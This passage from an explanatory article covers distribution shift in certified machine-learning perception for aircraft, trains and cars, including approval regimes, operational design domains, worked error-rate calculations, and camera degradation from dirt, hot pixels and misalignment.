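# Sources of distribution shift in fielded safety-critical machine learning: aviation, rail and road vehicles

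## What approval certifies and what counts as a shift afterwards

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a machine-learning model and the conditions it meets in use. In many software products, it mainly reduces accuracy. In aircraft, trains and road vehicles, a model may be part of a safety function and stay in service for years, and a shift can cause a camera system to miss a person on the track. Developers gather their data before release, with certain cameras, in certain places and under the rules in force at the time. Afterwards, lenses age, operators open new routes, towns rebuild junctions and legislators change traffic law, but the model stays the same until someone retrains it.

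The part most exposed to such change is the perception component, the learned part that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into objects, lanes, runways or signals. In a camera-based component, an image signal processor typically turns raw sensor values into an image, and a neural network converts the image into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "runway", a position and a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then discards the boxes with low scores and uses stored figures for the lens and its mounting to work out where the remaining objects lie in space. Another part of the system then brakes, steers or warns a pilot. One example is PilotEye, a product for fixed-wing aircraft. According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, it scans for birds, gliders and parachutes and alerts the crew, as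 a backup to existing traffic-avoidance equipment.

To train such a component, people mark the gliders in a large set of images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its boxes match the marks. Nobody writes down what a glider looks like. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, attribute the shortcomings of the established aviation standards to this change from requirements to data. Under DO-178, the guidance for airborne software, a developer traces each requirement to code and each piece of code to a test, but a trained network has no line of code for "glider" to trace.

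To measure the error rate, the developer runs the finished model on labelled data held back for testing and counts missed objects, false detections and objects put in the wrong place. If a component makes no errors in n independent test cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a claim of 1 error in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 cases without an error. Successive frames of one video are not independent, so the cases must be separate encounters rather than individual images. The calculation holds only for the kinds of encounters the developer sampled, so an approval based on an error rate also depends on a description of where the test cases came from.

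### Who examines the evidence, and when

Airliners and their equipment must be certified before they enter service. The manufacturer demonstrates compliance, the authority (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, or the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) reviews the demonstration, and any significant change to the approved design must also be approved. This process is still being developed for learned components. In November 2025 EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March, the agency still had to answer them in September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual aviation domains. Meanwhile, developers work from EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose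 second issue dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) put a third issue, with more on advanced automation, out for comment until 12 August.

Rail vehicles in the European Union also need permission before they run. The EU Agency for Railways, or a national safety authority if the vehicle will run in only one country, authorises a vehicle type for a stated area of use (the networks on which it may run). The train operator must then check that the vehicle suits each route. Road vehicles in the Union need type approval, for which a national authority examines a representative vehicle. The approval is valid in every member state, and the manufacturer must return to the authority when an update alters approved characteristics.

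In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which contain little about learned perception, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates possible defects once vehicles are on the road. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles and fix the defect free of charge. Software defects are often fixed by an update over the mobile network. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. Under this system, a manufacturer can release a car without showing its test data to anyone outside the company, and the public record of a shift often begins with a recall notice.

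### Operational domain, ODD and learning assurance

Engineers specify the conditions of use as parameters so that they can sample from them. An operational design domain (ODD) uses such parameters to state the conditions, such as place, weather, light and speed, under which a component should work. In aviation, EASA's second issue of its concept paper uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the learned component inside it. Road engineers, who introduced the term ODD, use it for the whole vehicle. Werner and colleagues warn readers about this difference, which makes documents from the two industries easy to misread.

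EASA's ODD lists each parameter "together with the range and distribution", and the distribution matters as well as the range. Suppose a landing camera's ODD allows any height of the sun above the horizon and specifies that one approach in twenty takes place with the sun below ten degrees. An airline that flies half its approaches with the sun that low stays within the limits on every flight, but it is no longer operating under the conditions for which the developer measured the error rate. The ODD also records dependencies between parameters, since the value of one may affect the allowed range of another.

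*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters of an operational design domain into environmental parameters, which are outside the aircraft; operational parameters, such as altitude and speed; and system health parameters, which determine whether the component must cope with ageing or failed parts. The paper works through a hypothetical component for the take-off phase, specified for speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The example's data include too few take-offs below sea level, so the designers restrict the model itself to altitudes of zero and above. The component as a whole must still produce an output at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which is about eleven feet below sea level, so something other than the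 model has to supply it.

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises and stays robust. It includes data management, which covers specifying, collecting, labelling and checking the data. A data set has good coverage, which EASA calls completeness, if it contains examples from the whole ODD. It is representative if conditions appear in it about as often as in use. A set with ten thousand sunny approaches and three hundred in snow may cover snow well and still misrepresent the conditions an airline in northern Norway flies in. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret the European guidance as requiring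 complete coverage, with proof that no critical gaps remain.

The second issue applies only to models that the developer freezes at approval. EASA also says that it will not at first accept any supervised-learning component that contains an item at development assurance level A or B, the two most stringent levels, which airworthiness practice associates with catastrophic and hazardous failures.

EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, but the same glossary says that out-of-distribution data are likely to include data collected "at a different time" from the data that created the model. Everything a component processes in its fifth year of service was collected at a different time, so a test of generalisation cannot by itself show that the component will perform well over a long service life. For that, the concept paper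 also relies on robustness, a separate property that covers all foreseeable conditions, and on monitoring in service. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and support gaps

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs x, such as images, changes while the probability of each correct answer y for a given x stays the same. For example, a car maker might test a pedestrian detector mainly by day and then sell the car to people who commute in the dark. Night images become more common and pedestrians look different in them, but they should still be labelled as pedestrians. Xu studies this case by splitting BDD100K,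 a public collection of 100,000 driving images, into day and night. The airline with its low-sun approaches is an aviation example of the same shift.

Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same input x changes. On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on lit streets without signs from 30 to 20 miles per hour. A camera system that had learned to read a row of street lamps without signs as "30" would then give the wrong answer for the same images. In aviation, a traffic detector trained to ignore small drones would become wrong if a later rule required it to report them. Training on more night images could correct a covariate shift to night driving, but training on more images with the old labels would not correct a concept shift, because those labels are now wrong.

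A support gap is a condition that occurs in use and never in the training or test data. For example, a detector trained before rental scooters reached a city encounters an adult standing upright while moving at 20 kilometres per hour. Kaakai and colleagues note that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the hypothetical component described above would encounter speeds for which it has no data.

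Some support gaps are harder to detect than others, and aviation vocabulary distinguishes outliers from novelties. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. A take-off at Mach 0.45 is an outlier, and a simple airspeed check catches it. A novelty lies inside every stated range but should count as outside the ODD, because the ODD lacks a parameter that would have excluded it. If the ODD for the street detector lists light, rain, speed and road type, the scooter rider passes every check. Covering the listed parameters more thoroughly does not reveal a novelty, because the relevant parameter is missing from the list.

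Real cases mix these types. Xu also lists label shift, in which the share of each correct answer changes, as when there are more cyclists in summer. If the image determines the answer, this is also covariate shift. If the image is ambiguous, such as a distant upright blur, the best guess changes too, because the blur is now more often a cyclist.

### World, sensor or defect

A failure in service is not by itself evidence of a shift. If a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has 1,000 encounters per vehicle each day and the error rate is still the tested 1 in 10,000, it will average 100 errors a day. A shift appears as a change in the error rate or a cluster of errors under one condition, and seldom in a single event.

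When the rate has risen, the cause may be a change in the world or in the sensor. Changes in the world include new light conditions, objects, places or rules. Changes in the sensor include mud on part of the lens, a bracket that has slipped by a degree, or a different camera fitted by a workshop. Both alter the pixels the network receives, but engineers can often tell them apart by which vehicles are affected. A dirty or crooked camera degrades one vehicle's performance wherever it goes, whereas a rebuilt junction affects every vehicle that passes it. This method fails when a change of camera supplier or an update to the image processor alters a whole production series at once, which can look like a change in the world from the statistics alone.

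An ordinary software defect, unlike a distribution shift, is already present at certification. In 2015 the FAA ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to restart the aircraft's electrical power at intervals, because a software counter in the generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and could shut down all the units at once. The aircraft's surroundings had not changed, and any test that ran for 248 days would have found the fault. Learned components can also contain such faults. EASA's glossary gives the example of temperatures recorded in Fahrenheit in a data set that expects Celsius, which are hard to spot because they look plausible.

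A workable test is whether the input that caused the failure belonged to the approved conditions on the day of approval. If it did, the failure comes from a defect or from the accepted error rate. If it did not, something has shifted. But one event can be both a shift and a defect, since "shift" describes how the data relate to use and "defect" describes a duty that someone failed to meet. For example, if an ODD includes heavy rain and the developer never recorded any, the result is a support gap statistically and also a development mistake, because the rain was in the specification.

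The cargo aircraft are a harder case, which Kaakai and colleagues read in two ways. Either the designers meant to exclude such aircraft and the operator has gone outside the design, or the specification lacked a requirement and its speed limit should rise, to Mach 0.5 in their example. The recorded speeds are the same on both readings, so only the designers' documented intention can decide between them. American recall law does not make this distinction. It counts as a "defect" any flaw that poses an unreasonable safety risk, including one in a component that worked as tested but met road conditions its makers had not anticipated. A recall notice that reports a defect therefore does not show whether the vehicle was used outside its design or the specification was incomplete.

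### How a rare condition dominates the error rate

The effect of a shift on safety depends on how often the untested condition occurs and how badly the component copes with it. Let r_in be the error rate under tested conditions, r_out the error rate outside them, and e the share of encounters in use that fall outside. The overall error rate R is then the weighted average

R = (1 − e)·r_in + e·r_out.

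Suppose the component fails in 1 of every 10,000 encounters under the tested conditions and 1 of every 10 outside them, and 1% of encounters fall outside. The tested conditions contribute 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 to the overall failure rate, and the untested conditions contribute 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The total is 0.001099, about eleven times the tested rate, and about nine-tenths of all failures occur in the untested conditions.

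How small must e be for the overall rate to stay below twice the tested one? Setting R < 2·r_in and solving gives e < r_in / (r_out − r_in), which here is 0.0001 / 0.0999, or about 1 in 1,000. The same calculation for other values gives the overall error rate as a multiple of the tested 1 in 10,000:

| Share of encounters outside tested conditions (e) | Component fails 1 in 100 there | Fails 1 in 10 there | Always fails there |
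|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

The last column approximates the situation after a concept shift, when the component confidently returns the old answer to every affected input. The better the tested rate, the tighter the limit on e. A developer who improves r_in tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, must also cut e or r_out about tenfold to keep the benefit, because past a certain point improving the tested rate alone achieves almost nothing.

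For a covariate shift, the developer can often calculate this sum in advance, without new data. Suppose a detector errs once in 20,000 encounters by day and once in 2,000 by night, and night makes up 10% of the test set. The measured error rate is then 0.000095. If 40% of encounters in customer use happen at night, the rate in use is 0.6 × 0.00005 + 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.00023, about 2.4 times as high. With a support gap, both e and r_out are unknown, because a test set that lacks a condition contains no information about failures in it. Random sampling can at least bound e. If a particular condition is absent from n encounters drawn at random from real operation, it makes up less than about 3/n of encounters, with 95% confidence, so about 3,000 random encounters would lower the bound to 1 in 1,000. But test drives on chosen routes are not random samples, many unnamed conditions can together make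 up a larger share than any single one, and the bound covers only the period sampled.

R is also an average, so it can mislead about who bears the risk. If one car in a hundred has a camera that slipped on its bracket, e for the fleet is 1% and the fleet's failure rate rises elevenfold. For that car's occupants, e is 100%, and the component fails in one encounter out of ten, a thousand times the tested rate, until someone repairs the camera.

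Detection reduces the added errors in proportion to the share of untested encounters it catches. If the system recognises nine out of ten untested encounters and hands back control, the remaining tenth is equivalent to an e of 0.1%, and errors per encounter fall to about twice the tested rate. This figure assumes that the handover is safe and that the monitor catches novelties as well as outliers.

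### A general bound that is too loose to use

One might hope for a guarantee that does not require guesses about r_out. Statistics has one. Let P be the distribution of cases (inputs with their correct answers) in testing and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of cases. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the loss on each case lies between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), then

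expected loss under Q ≤ expected loss under P + TV(P, Q).

Turning P into Q requires moving TV(P, Q) of probability from some cases to others. At worst, all of it moves from cases the component gets right to cases it gets wrong, and the expected loss rises by exactly TV(P, Q).

In the example, if 1% of encounters in use fall under conditions that never occurred in testing and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is exactly 0.01. The bound then allows an error rate of up to 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, which is 101 times the tested rate. The mixture formula gave eleven times the tested rate; the bound is higher because it in effect sets r_out to 1, assuming an error in every encounter under new conditions. Guaranteeing no more than double the tested rate would require a distance of at most 1 in 10,000. For the most serious aircraft failures, which under European guidance should be rarer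 than about one in a billion flight hours, the distance would have to be about that small too, and no fleet stays that close to its test data over a winter.

The bound can also be too high to be useful when nothing important has gone wrong. A single dead pixel makes nearly every image from a camera differ from the images in the test set, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows a 100% error rate for a fault that would not affect any detector. The bound does not account for which differences matter to the component, and tightening it requires assumptions about which ones do.

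Engineers cannot directly measure the distance between the distributions behind two sets of photographs. No two photographs are identical, so comparing the samples directly gives a distance of 1 even when both sets come from the same road on the same day. Engineers can instead compare a few measured quantities, such as brightness, time of day or the network's own scores. This can show that the distance is large but not that it is small, because the distributions may still differ in something nobody measured.

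## Cameras that become dirty, damaged or misaligned

Unlike a dead pixel, a leaf on the lens is likely to hide a pedestrian. To measure how much a fault degrades detection, engineers have to run the same detector with a fault-free lens and a faulty one. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a public road. It describes a German research system of the same name, in which test cars and roadside masts exchange lists of the objects that their cameras, lidars and radars detect. The team also built software that monitors the cameras' condition, and ran the lens test to measure what such monitoring could prevent.

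### One detector, three lenses

The detector came from YOLO, a widely used family of networks that find all the objects in an image in one pass. The team drove with a clear lens, a broken lens and a lens partly covered by a leaf, and measured the detector's F1 score and mean average precision (mAP), which both run from 0 to 1. The F1 score combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports. The mAP also accounts for false and missed detections, but it averages over the confidence thresholds below which the software might discard a box.

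| Lens | Samples | F1 | mAP | Errors per correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Broken | 50 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 3.9 |

The last column is calculated from the F1 score, assuming the score pools objects of all classes. If T is the number of correct detections and E is the number of missed objects plus false detections, then F1 = 2T / (2T + E), so E/T = 2/F1 − 2. The detector made about 7 errors for every 10 correct detections behind the clear lens, and about 39 behind the leaf.

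With so few samples, some of these differences could be due to chance. A simple check treats each sample as an independent trial that succeeds with probability F1. The drop from the clear to the covered lens is 0.40, with a 95% margin of about ±0.17, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The drop from the clear to the broken lens is 0.15, with a margin of about ±0.18, so chance could explain all of it. These margins are rough because one sample can contain several objects, which would narrow them, and neighbouring frames from one drive resemble each other, which would widen them. The test gives good evidence that a leaf can more than halve a detector's score, but only weak evidence about broken lenses.

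Wan and colleagues describe a steady decline as the lens gets worse, but the order of the results depends on which crack and which leaf they used, and they give the size of neither. A smaller leaf or a larger crack could reverse the order. The test also does not measure how often lenses on the road get into this state. In the formula from the previous section, the test therefore helps to estimate r_out, the error rate under the untested condition, but not e, the share of encounters under that condition.

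### Dirt, cracks and weak lasers

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into five categories according to their cause. (Exteroceptive sensors measure the surroundings rather than the vehicle itself.)

| Category | In a camera | In a lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels | Weaker laser, worn scanning mechanism |
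| Environmental | Dirt, ice, condensation, glare | Dirt on the window, fog |
| Calibration | Changed focal length or mounting angle | Wrong distances, tilted mounting |
| Software | Dropped frames, failed colour reconstruction | Lost or misordered data packets |
| Synergistic (several causes at once) | Cracked lens with condensation in the crack | Scanner fault in fog |

The category of a fault affects which safety analysis a manufacturer has to do. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, which include most hardware, calibration and software faults. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and Possenti and colleagues place the environmental faults there. A crack and a splash of mud therefore fall under different standards even if they blank out the same part of the image, and a crack that lets in moisture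 falls under both.

How dirt affects the image depends on its size and its distance from the lens. If a camera has an aperture 3 millimetres wide, sits 30 millimetres behind a windscreen and is focused far away, the light it collects from any distant point is a parallel beam 3 millimetres wide. A speck of mud 1 millimetre across on the windscreen blocks at most a ninth of the beam's area, so it appears as a faint grey blur about 8 degrees wide, through which a detector may still find a car. A leaf 30 millimetres wide blocks the beam completely across about 48 degrees of the view. No detector, however well trained, can find a pedestrian in that part of the image, so only another sensor can cover it.

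A thin film of dirt or a faint blur causes a covariate shift. Training on such images can help, and developers can collect them by driving with dirty lenses. Dirt also scatters light from the sun or headlights across the image, and the resulting glare can reduce contrast more than the dirt itself does.

Ice and condensation are temporary. Water condenses on glass colder than the dew point of the surrounding air, for instance when a train enters a warm, humid station hall from the cold, and blurs the image until the glass warms up. A developer who records only in steady weather will not capture these blurred images. The housing can also develop a permanent leak. Possenti and colleagues list corrosion of the seals by salt and humidity, which lets moisture into the sensor and can short-circuit it.

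As a lidar ages, its laser diodes lose power, its photodetectors lose sensitivity and its scanning mechanism wears out. Light returning from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so the lidar's detection range for that surface is proportional to the square root of the laser's power. A laser that has lost 30% of its output keeps about 84% of its range, so a wall that was just detectable at 200 metres is now detectable only up to about 167. Dirt on the window weakens the signal twice, because the light passes through it on the way out and on the way back. If the window lets through 80% of the light each way, 64% of the signal remains and the range falls to 80% of its original value. The network then receives fewer points from distant objects than it did in training, although nothing on the road has changed.

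Vehicles with several sensors can tolerate many of these faults, since a radar still measures distance when the sun blinds the camera. Possenti and colleagues point out that this works only if the sensors fail independently. Mud from a truck ahead can cover the camera, lidar window and radar cover at once.

### Recognising a bad image

Wan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise bad weather, blocked lenses and permanent sensor faults from raw camera images. They combined recordings from reliability tests with public driving data, and physically induced the faults that were rare in both sources. Of the four models they compared, the neural network ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 97.2%, but they chose a vision transformer with 96.7% accuracy because it generalised better to unseen data sets. The figure of over 97% in the summary is therefore for ConvNeXt, not the model they chose.

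A classifier with 97% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms when degraded images are rare. Suppose it catches 97% of degraded images and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, and 1 image in 100 is degraded. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 97 of the 100 degraded ones and 297 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about three in four alarms are false. A car's software can avoid most isolated false alarms by acting only when the classifier has flagged nearly every image for several seconds, because damage such as a crack persists from one image to the next. Waiting does not help when an unusual scene, such as a long dark tunnel, causes a false alarm in every frame.

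The classifier is also a learned model, trained on the faults its developers thought of. Wan and colleagues suggest that the vehicle respond to an alarm by warning the driver, asking for the lens to be cleaned or relying on other sensors.

### Hot pixels

Some damage, such as hot pixels, builds up even in an unused camera. A hot pixel stays bright because it leaks current even without light. The leaked current adds to the signal in proportion to the exposure time, and the camera's gain (its ISO setting) amplifies it. Gain rises in dim light, so hot pixels stand out most at night.

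Sensor defects appear at a nearly constant rate. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025), a review of methods of dating photographs by such defects, cites a study that found 0.035 new defects per megapixel per month, or about three a year for an 8-megapixel camera. Each defect appears abruptly from one image to the next and normally lasts for the life of the sensor, although a day at 110 °C can repair nearly all of them.

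Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, measured cameras ranging from large single-lens reflex models to mobile phones and fitted a power law. For CMOS sensors, the type in most current cameras, the number of new defects per year and square millimetre is proportional to

(pixel size)^−3.07 × (ISO)^0.5.

Halving the pixel size multiplies the defect rate per square millimetre by 2^3.07, or about 8.4. In a thesis from the same research group, Thomas (2016) measured a factor of 8.9. Because the same area then holds four times as many pixels, the share of defective pixels rises only by a factor of about 2.1. If the maker keeps the pixel count and shrinks the sensor to a quarter of its area, the total number of defects rises by the same factor. A carmaker that fits a newer camera with finer pixels should expect it to develop defects faster than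 the one it tested.

Under the formula, quadrupling the gain doubles the number of visible defects, but individual cameras can differ considerably. Jöchl and Uhl cite one in which visible defects rose from 34 at ISO 100 to 250 at ISO 1600, a factor of 7, where the CMOS formula predicts 4. Their own eight cameras matched the formula only in part. A Nikon gained 14 defects between two sessions and 9 before the next, against a prediction of 3. Two Pentax models showed no growth at ISO 3200, probably because their software hides defects at high gain. The formula can estimate whether a camera will have ten hot pixels or a thousand, but it can't predict how many a particular camera will have.

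The main cause of hot pixels is cosmic radiation. Particles from space strike the atmosphere and release neutrons, and a neutron that hits the sensor can knock a silicon atom out of place and leave a spot that leaks current. *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors* (Theuwissen, 2005) compared sensors kept on a shelf in Belgium with others flown to Tokyo and back twice. Each round trip included about a day in the air at 33,000 feet and added as many hot pixels as about 100 days on the shelf. Sensors that travelled by ship for 80 days gained no more than those on the shelf. Three months in a Swiss mountain laboratory at 3,450 metres raised the rate of severe hot pixels almost tenfold.

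By Theuwissen's calculation, an aircraft on this route is exposed to 118 times as many neutrons as his shelf in Belgium, 616 times as many protons and only 4 times as many muons (another product of cosmic rays). On the mountain the factors are 9, 20 and 2 respectively. Only the neutron factors are close to the observed increases of about 100 times on the aircraft and 10 times on the mountain. This match is the evidence that neutrons are the cause. Radiation does not explain every hot pixel, though. In a laboratory 250 metres underground, severe hot pixels became 10 to 1,000 times rarer, but faint ones appeared almost as often as before. *Ageing effects on image sensors due to terrestrial cosmic radiation* (Theuwissen, Horemans and Nampoothiri, 2011) later supported the sea-level results with accelerated tests in a neutron beam.

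Theuwissen's sensors travelled as freight, which matters for aviation because it means a landing camera ages through the whole cruise, even if the crew uses it only for the last few minutes. An airliner that flies 3,500 hours a year is in the air 40% of the time, so its cameras would gain hot pixels about 40 times as fast as cameras on the ground. With Jöchl and Uhl's constants, an 8-megapixel CMOS sensor with 3-micrometre pixels at ISO 400 would gain about 6 a year on the ground and about 240 in the aircraft. The aircraft figure is an extrapolation because Theuwissen flew CCD sensors, an older type, although he argues that neutrons damage silicon in the same way whatever the sensor design. Jöchl and Uhl also found no defects in fingerprint sensors that had travelled on an aircraft for 127 days. Either those sensors do not develop defects or their software conceals them.

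Even 240 hot pixels are only 0.003% of the image, but they matter more when two lie close together. A colour sensor measures one colour per pixel and calculates the others from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, spreads a defect to the pixels around it in both CCD and CMOS sensors (*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, 2025). Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, calculated that two defects inside a 5-by-5 pixel block can spoil a 16-by-16 block after demosaicing and JPEG compression. On a 20-megapixel sensor, 128 hot pixels give a 4% chance of such a pair, and a sensor with 4-micrometre pixels can reach that number in 3.2 years at ISO 3200.

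If an 8-megapixel car camera spreads 3,840 pixels over 120 degrees, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 100 metres is about 31 pixels high and 9 wide, so a spoiled 16-by-16-pixel block could cover half of the pedestrian. Such an overlap is rare, and the block would be smaller in a driving system that does not compress its images with JPEG. The effect on a detector remains unmeasured, because these studies count only defects. Developers who know the growth rate of hot pixels can easily prepare for them by adding artificial ones to the training images, and maintenance staff can find real ones by taking a picture with the lens covered.

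### A camera that points slightly the wrong way

Camera calibration consists of stored values for the lens (intrinsic parameters) and for the camera's position and angle on the vehicle (extrinsic parameters). If the camera shifts on its mount and the stored angles stay the same, the software puts every object in the wrong place.

A sideways error is the simpler case. If the camera has turned by an angle δ, an object at distance d appears shifted by d × tan δ. At 100 metres, one degree gives a shift of 1.75 metres, half the width of a typical motorway lane, so a car in the next lane appears to straddle the line. A train that needs a kilometre to stop can tolerate less error, because at that distance a tenth of a degree gives the same shift. This is more than the width between the rails, so a person on the track may appear to be beside it.

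An error in tilt is worse, because software using a single camera often estimates distance from how far below the horizon an object touches the ground. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and a pedestrian is 50 metres ahead, the pedestrian's feet appear at an angle θ below the horizon, where tan θ = 1.4/50, so θ is 1.60 degrees. The software computes the distance as 1.4/tan θ. If the camera tips forward by half a degree, the feet appear half a degree higher in the image, the software measures θ as 1.10 degrees, and the computed distance is 73 metres, almost 50% too far. If the camera tips backwards by the same amount, the computed distance is 38 metres and the car brakes too early.

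| Error in the angle | Sideways shift at 50 m | Sideways shift at 100 m | Computed distance of a pedestrian at 50 m (camera tipped forward) | Computed distance of a pedestrian at 100 m (camera tipped forward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.09 m | 0.17 m | 53 m | 114 m |
| 0.5° | 0.44 m | 0.87 m | 73 m | 266 m |
| 1° | 0.87 m | 1.75 m | 133 m | None: the feet appear above the horizon |

When a camera's bracket slips, the image stays as sharp as before and the detector still draws its box around the pedestrian, so F1 and mAP scores that compare boxes within the image would hardly change. A classifier that looks for dirt and damage, like the one in VALISENS, would find nothing. If the component outputs a distance, the correct output for the same image has changed, so the slip causes a concept shift.

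Possenti and colleagues distinguish gradual calibration drift, caused by ageing or vibration, from the abrupt change that follows a shock or a repair. They consider gradual drift especially insidious because the system keeps working while its sensors' measurements slowly diverge. Comparing those measurements can reveal the drift. If the lidar measures 50 metres and the camera 73, one of them has moved. Fusion software that only gives more weight to the clearer sensor does not solve the problem, because both appear to be working properly.

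Replacing a windscreen is a common example of an abrupt change. In many cars the forward camera sits on a bracket fixed to the glass, so the camera moves too, and manufacturers commonly require recalibration afterwards. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list misplaced sensors, vehicle impacts and distortion by the windscreen among the factors that degrade automotive cameras. Neither they nor Possenti and colleagues report measured misalignment angles for cars leaving a workshop, so the size of the problem in actual fleets is uncertain. To keep the computed distance of the pedestrian at 50 metres within 10% of the true value, the workshop must set the camera's tilt to within about 0.15 degrees. On a bracket 40 millimetres long, shifting one end by a tenth of a millimetre, about the thickness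 of a sheet of paper, tilts the camera by about that much.

### Does heat wear out the optics?

Wan and colleagues expected slow wear as well as sudden damage, so they put cameras through thermal cycling, which repeatedly heats and cools a component to imitate years of use in a short time. They followed LV124, a standard that German carmakers wrote for electrical parts. The initial tests showed no significant decalibration or gradual loss of sharpness, so the team designed its monitor to look for sudden faults.

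Yet the same paper cites earlier studies that did find changes in intrinsic calibration (Li and colleagues, 2022; Kettelgerdes, Bohm and Elger, 2021) and loss of sharpness (Pandey and colleagues, 2023). Kettelgerdes is also an author of VALISENS, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups.

Pandey and colleagues and Wan and colleagues may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Pandey and colleagues simulated how heat changes a camera's sharpness. A lens that expands in a hot car and shrinks back in the evening could blur every summer afternoon and still pass a thermal cycling test, if the engineers measured it cold before and after. Thermal cycling on a test bench also does not reproduce the vibration that loosens a mounting, or the camera's movement against the windscreen or car body. Wan and colleagues could therefore be right about the lens even if cameras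 in service drift out of alignment with the vehicle.

The negative result also carries limited weight on its own, because the paper does not report the number of cameras and cycles or the size of change the test could have detected. A shift of a tenth of a degree may be too small to count as significant in a bench test and still move the estimated position of a pedestrian at 100 metres by 14 metres. The result gives some reason to work on sudden faults first, but it does not justify going ten years without a calibration check.

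### Collecting faults before approval

Dirt, cracks and slipped brackets are all foreseeable, so a developer could in principle record them before release. Kaakai and colleagues make room for them in the operational design domain as system health parameters. The difficulty is their number. Shahbeigi and colleagues took an existing list of thirty factors that degrade a car camera, kept those that alter the image and gave each a few possible states, such as no scratch, a light scratch or a heavy one. They divided the factors into five groups and counted the possible combinations in each:

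| Group | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, misplaced sensor | 108 |
| Environment | Extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Windscreen distortion | 24 |

There are 252 cases if the groups are taken one at a time, and a team could stage these on a test track. But a real camera can be old, scratched, badly mounted and hot at once. Combining the five groups gives about 80 million possibilities, not counting night, rain or a different road. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical combinations to future work.

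Software can produce many of these images without a test track. Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to existing recordings, 41 of them for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. Most faults come in four degrees of severity, from mild to extreme, and gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, can worsen over a recording. The toolkit labels each frame with the fault, so a developer can measure how quickly a monitor detects it. Possenti and colleagues did not calibrate the degrees of severity against real worn sensors, so a detector that works with a simulated "severe" crack may fail with an ordinary real one. They also warn that the results measure a system's sensitivity to faults, not its safety.

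A fleet operator could supply the missing comparison between artificial faults and real wear. Workshops regularly remove old cameras, and an operator that kept them could film the same street through a camera with eight years of service and a new one of the same type. It could then adjust the artificial faults applied to the new camera's footage until it matched the old camera's.

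## The same model behind a replaced camera or new image processing

A workshop may also have to fit a different camera because the original is out of production or the supplier has changed the sensor chip. A manufacturer may put an existing model into a new vehicle or update the camera's software. None of these changes is a fault. The five categories of Possenti and colleagues include malfunctioning firmware, but not firmware that works as intended and still produces images different from those in the training data.

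### One model in two vehicles

Engineers at Mercedes-Benz used a simulation to isolate the effect of camera position (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*). Their data set, CamShift, contains 850 scenes recorded by two sets of six cameras on one virtual vehicle. One set had the positions typical of a sport utility vehicle (SUV). The other imitated a subcompact car, with cameras 50 centimetres lower, 90 centimetres closer together from front to rear and 20 centimetres closer from left to right. Both sets had the same lenses and recorded each scene at the same moments, so traffic, weather and light were identical.

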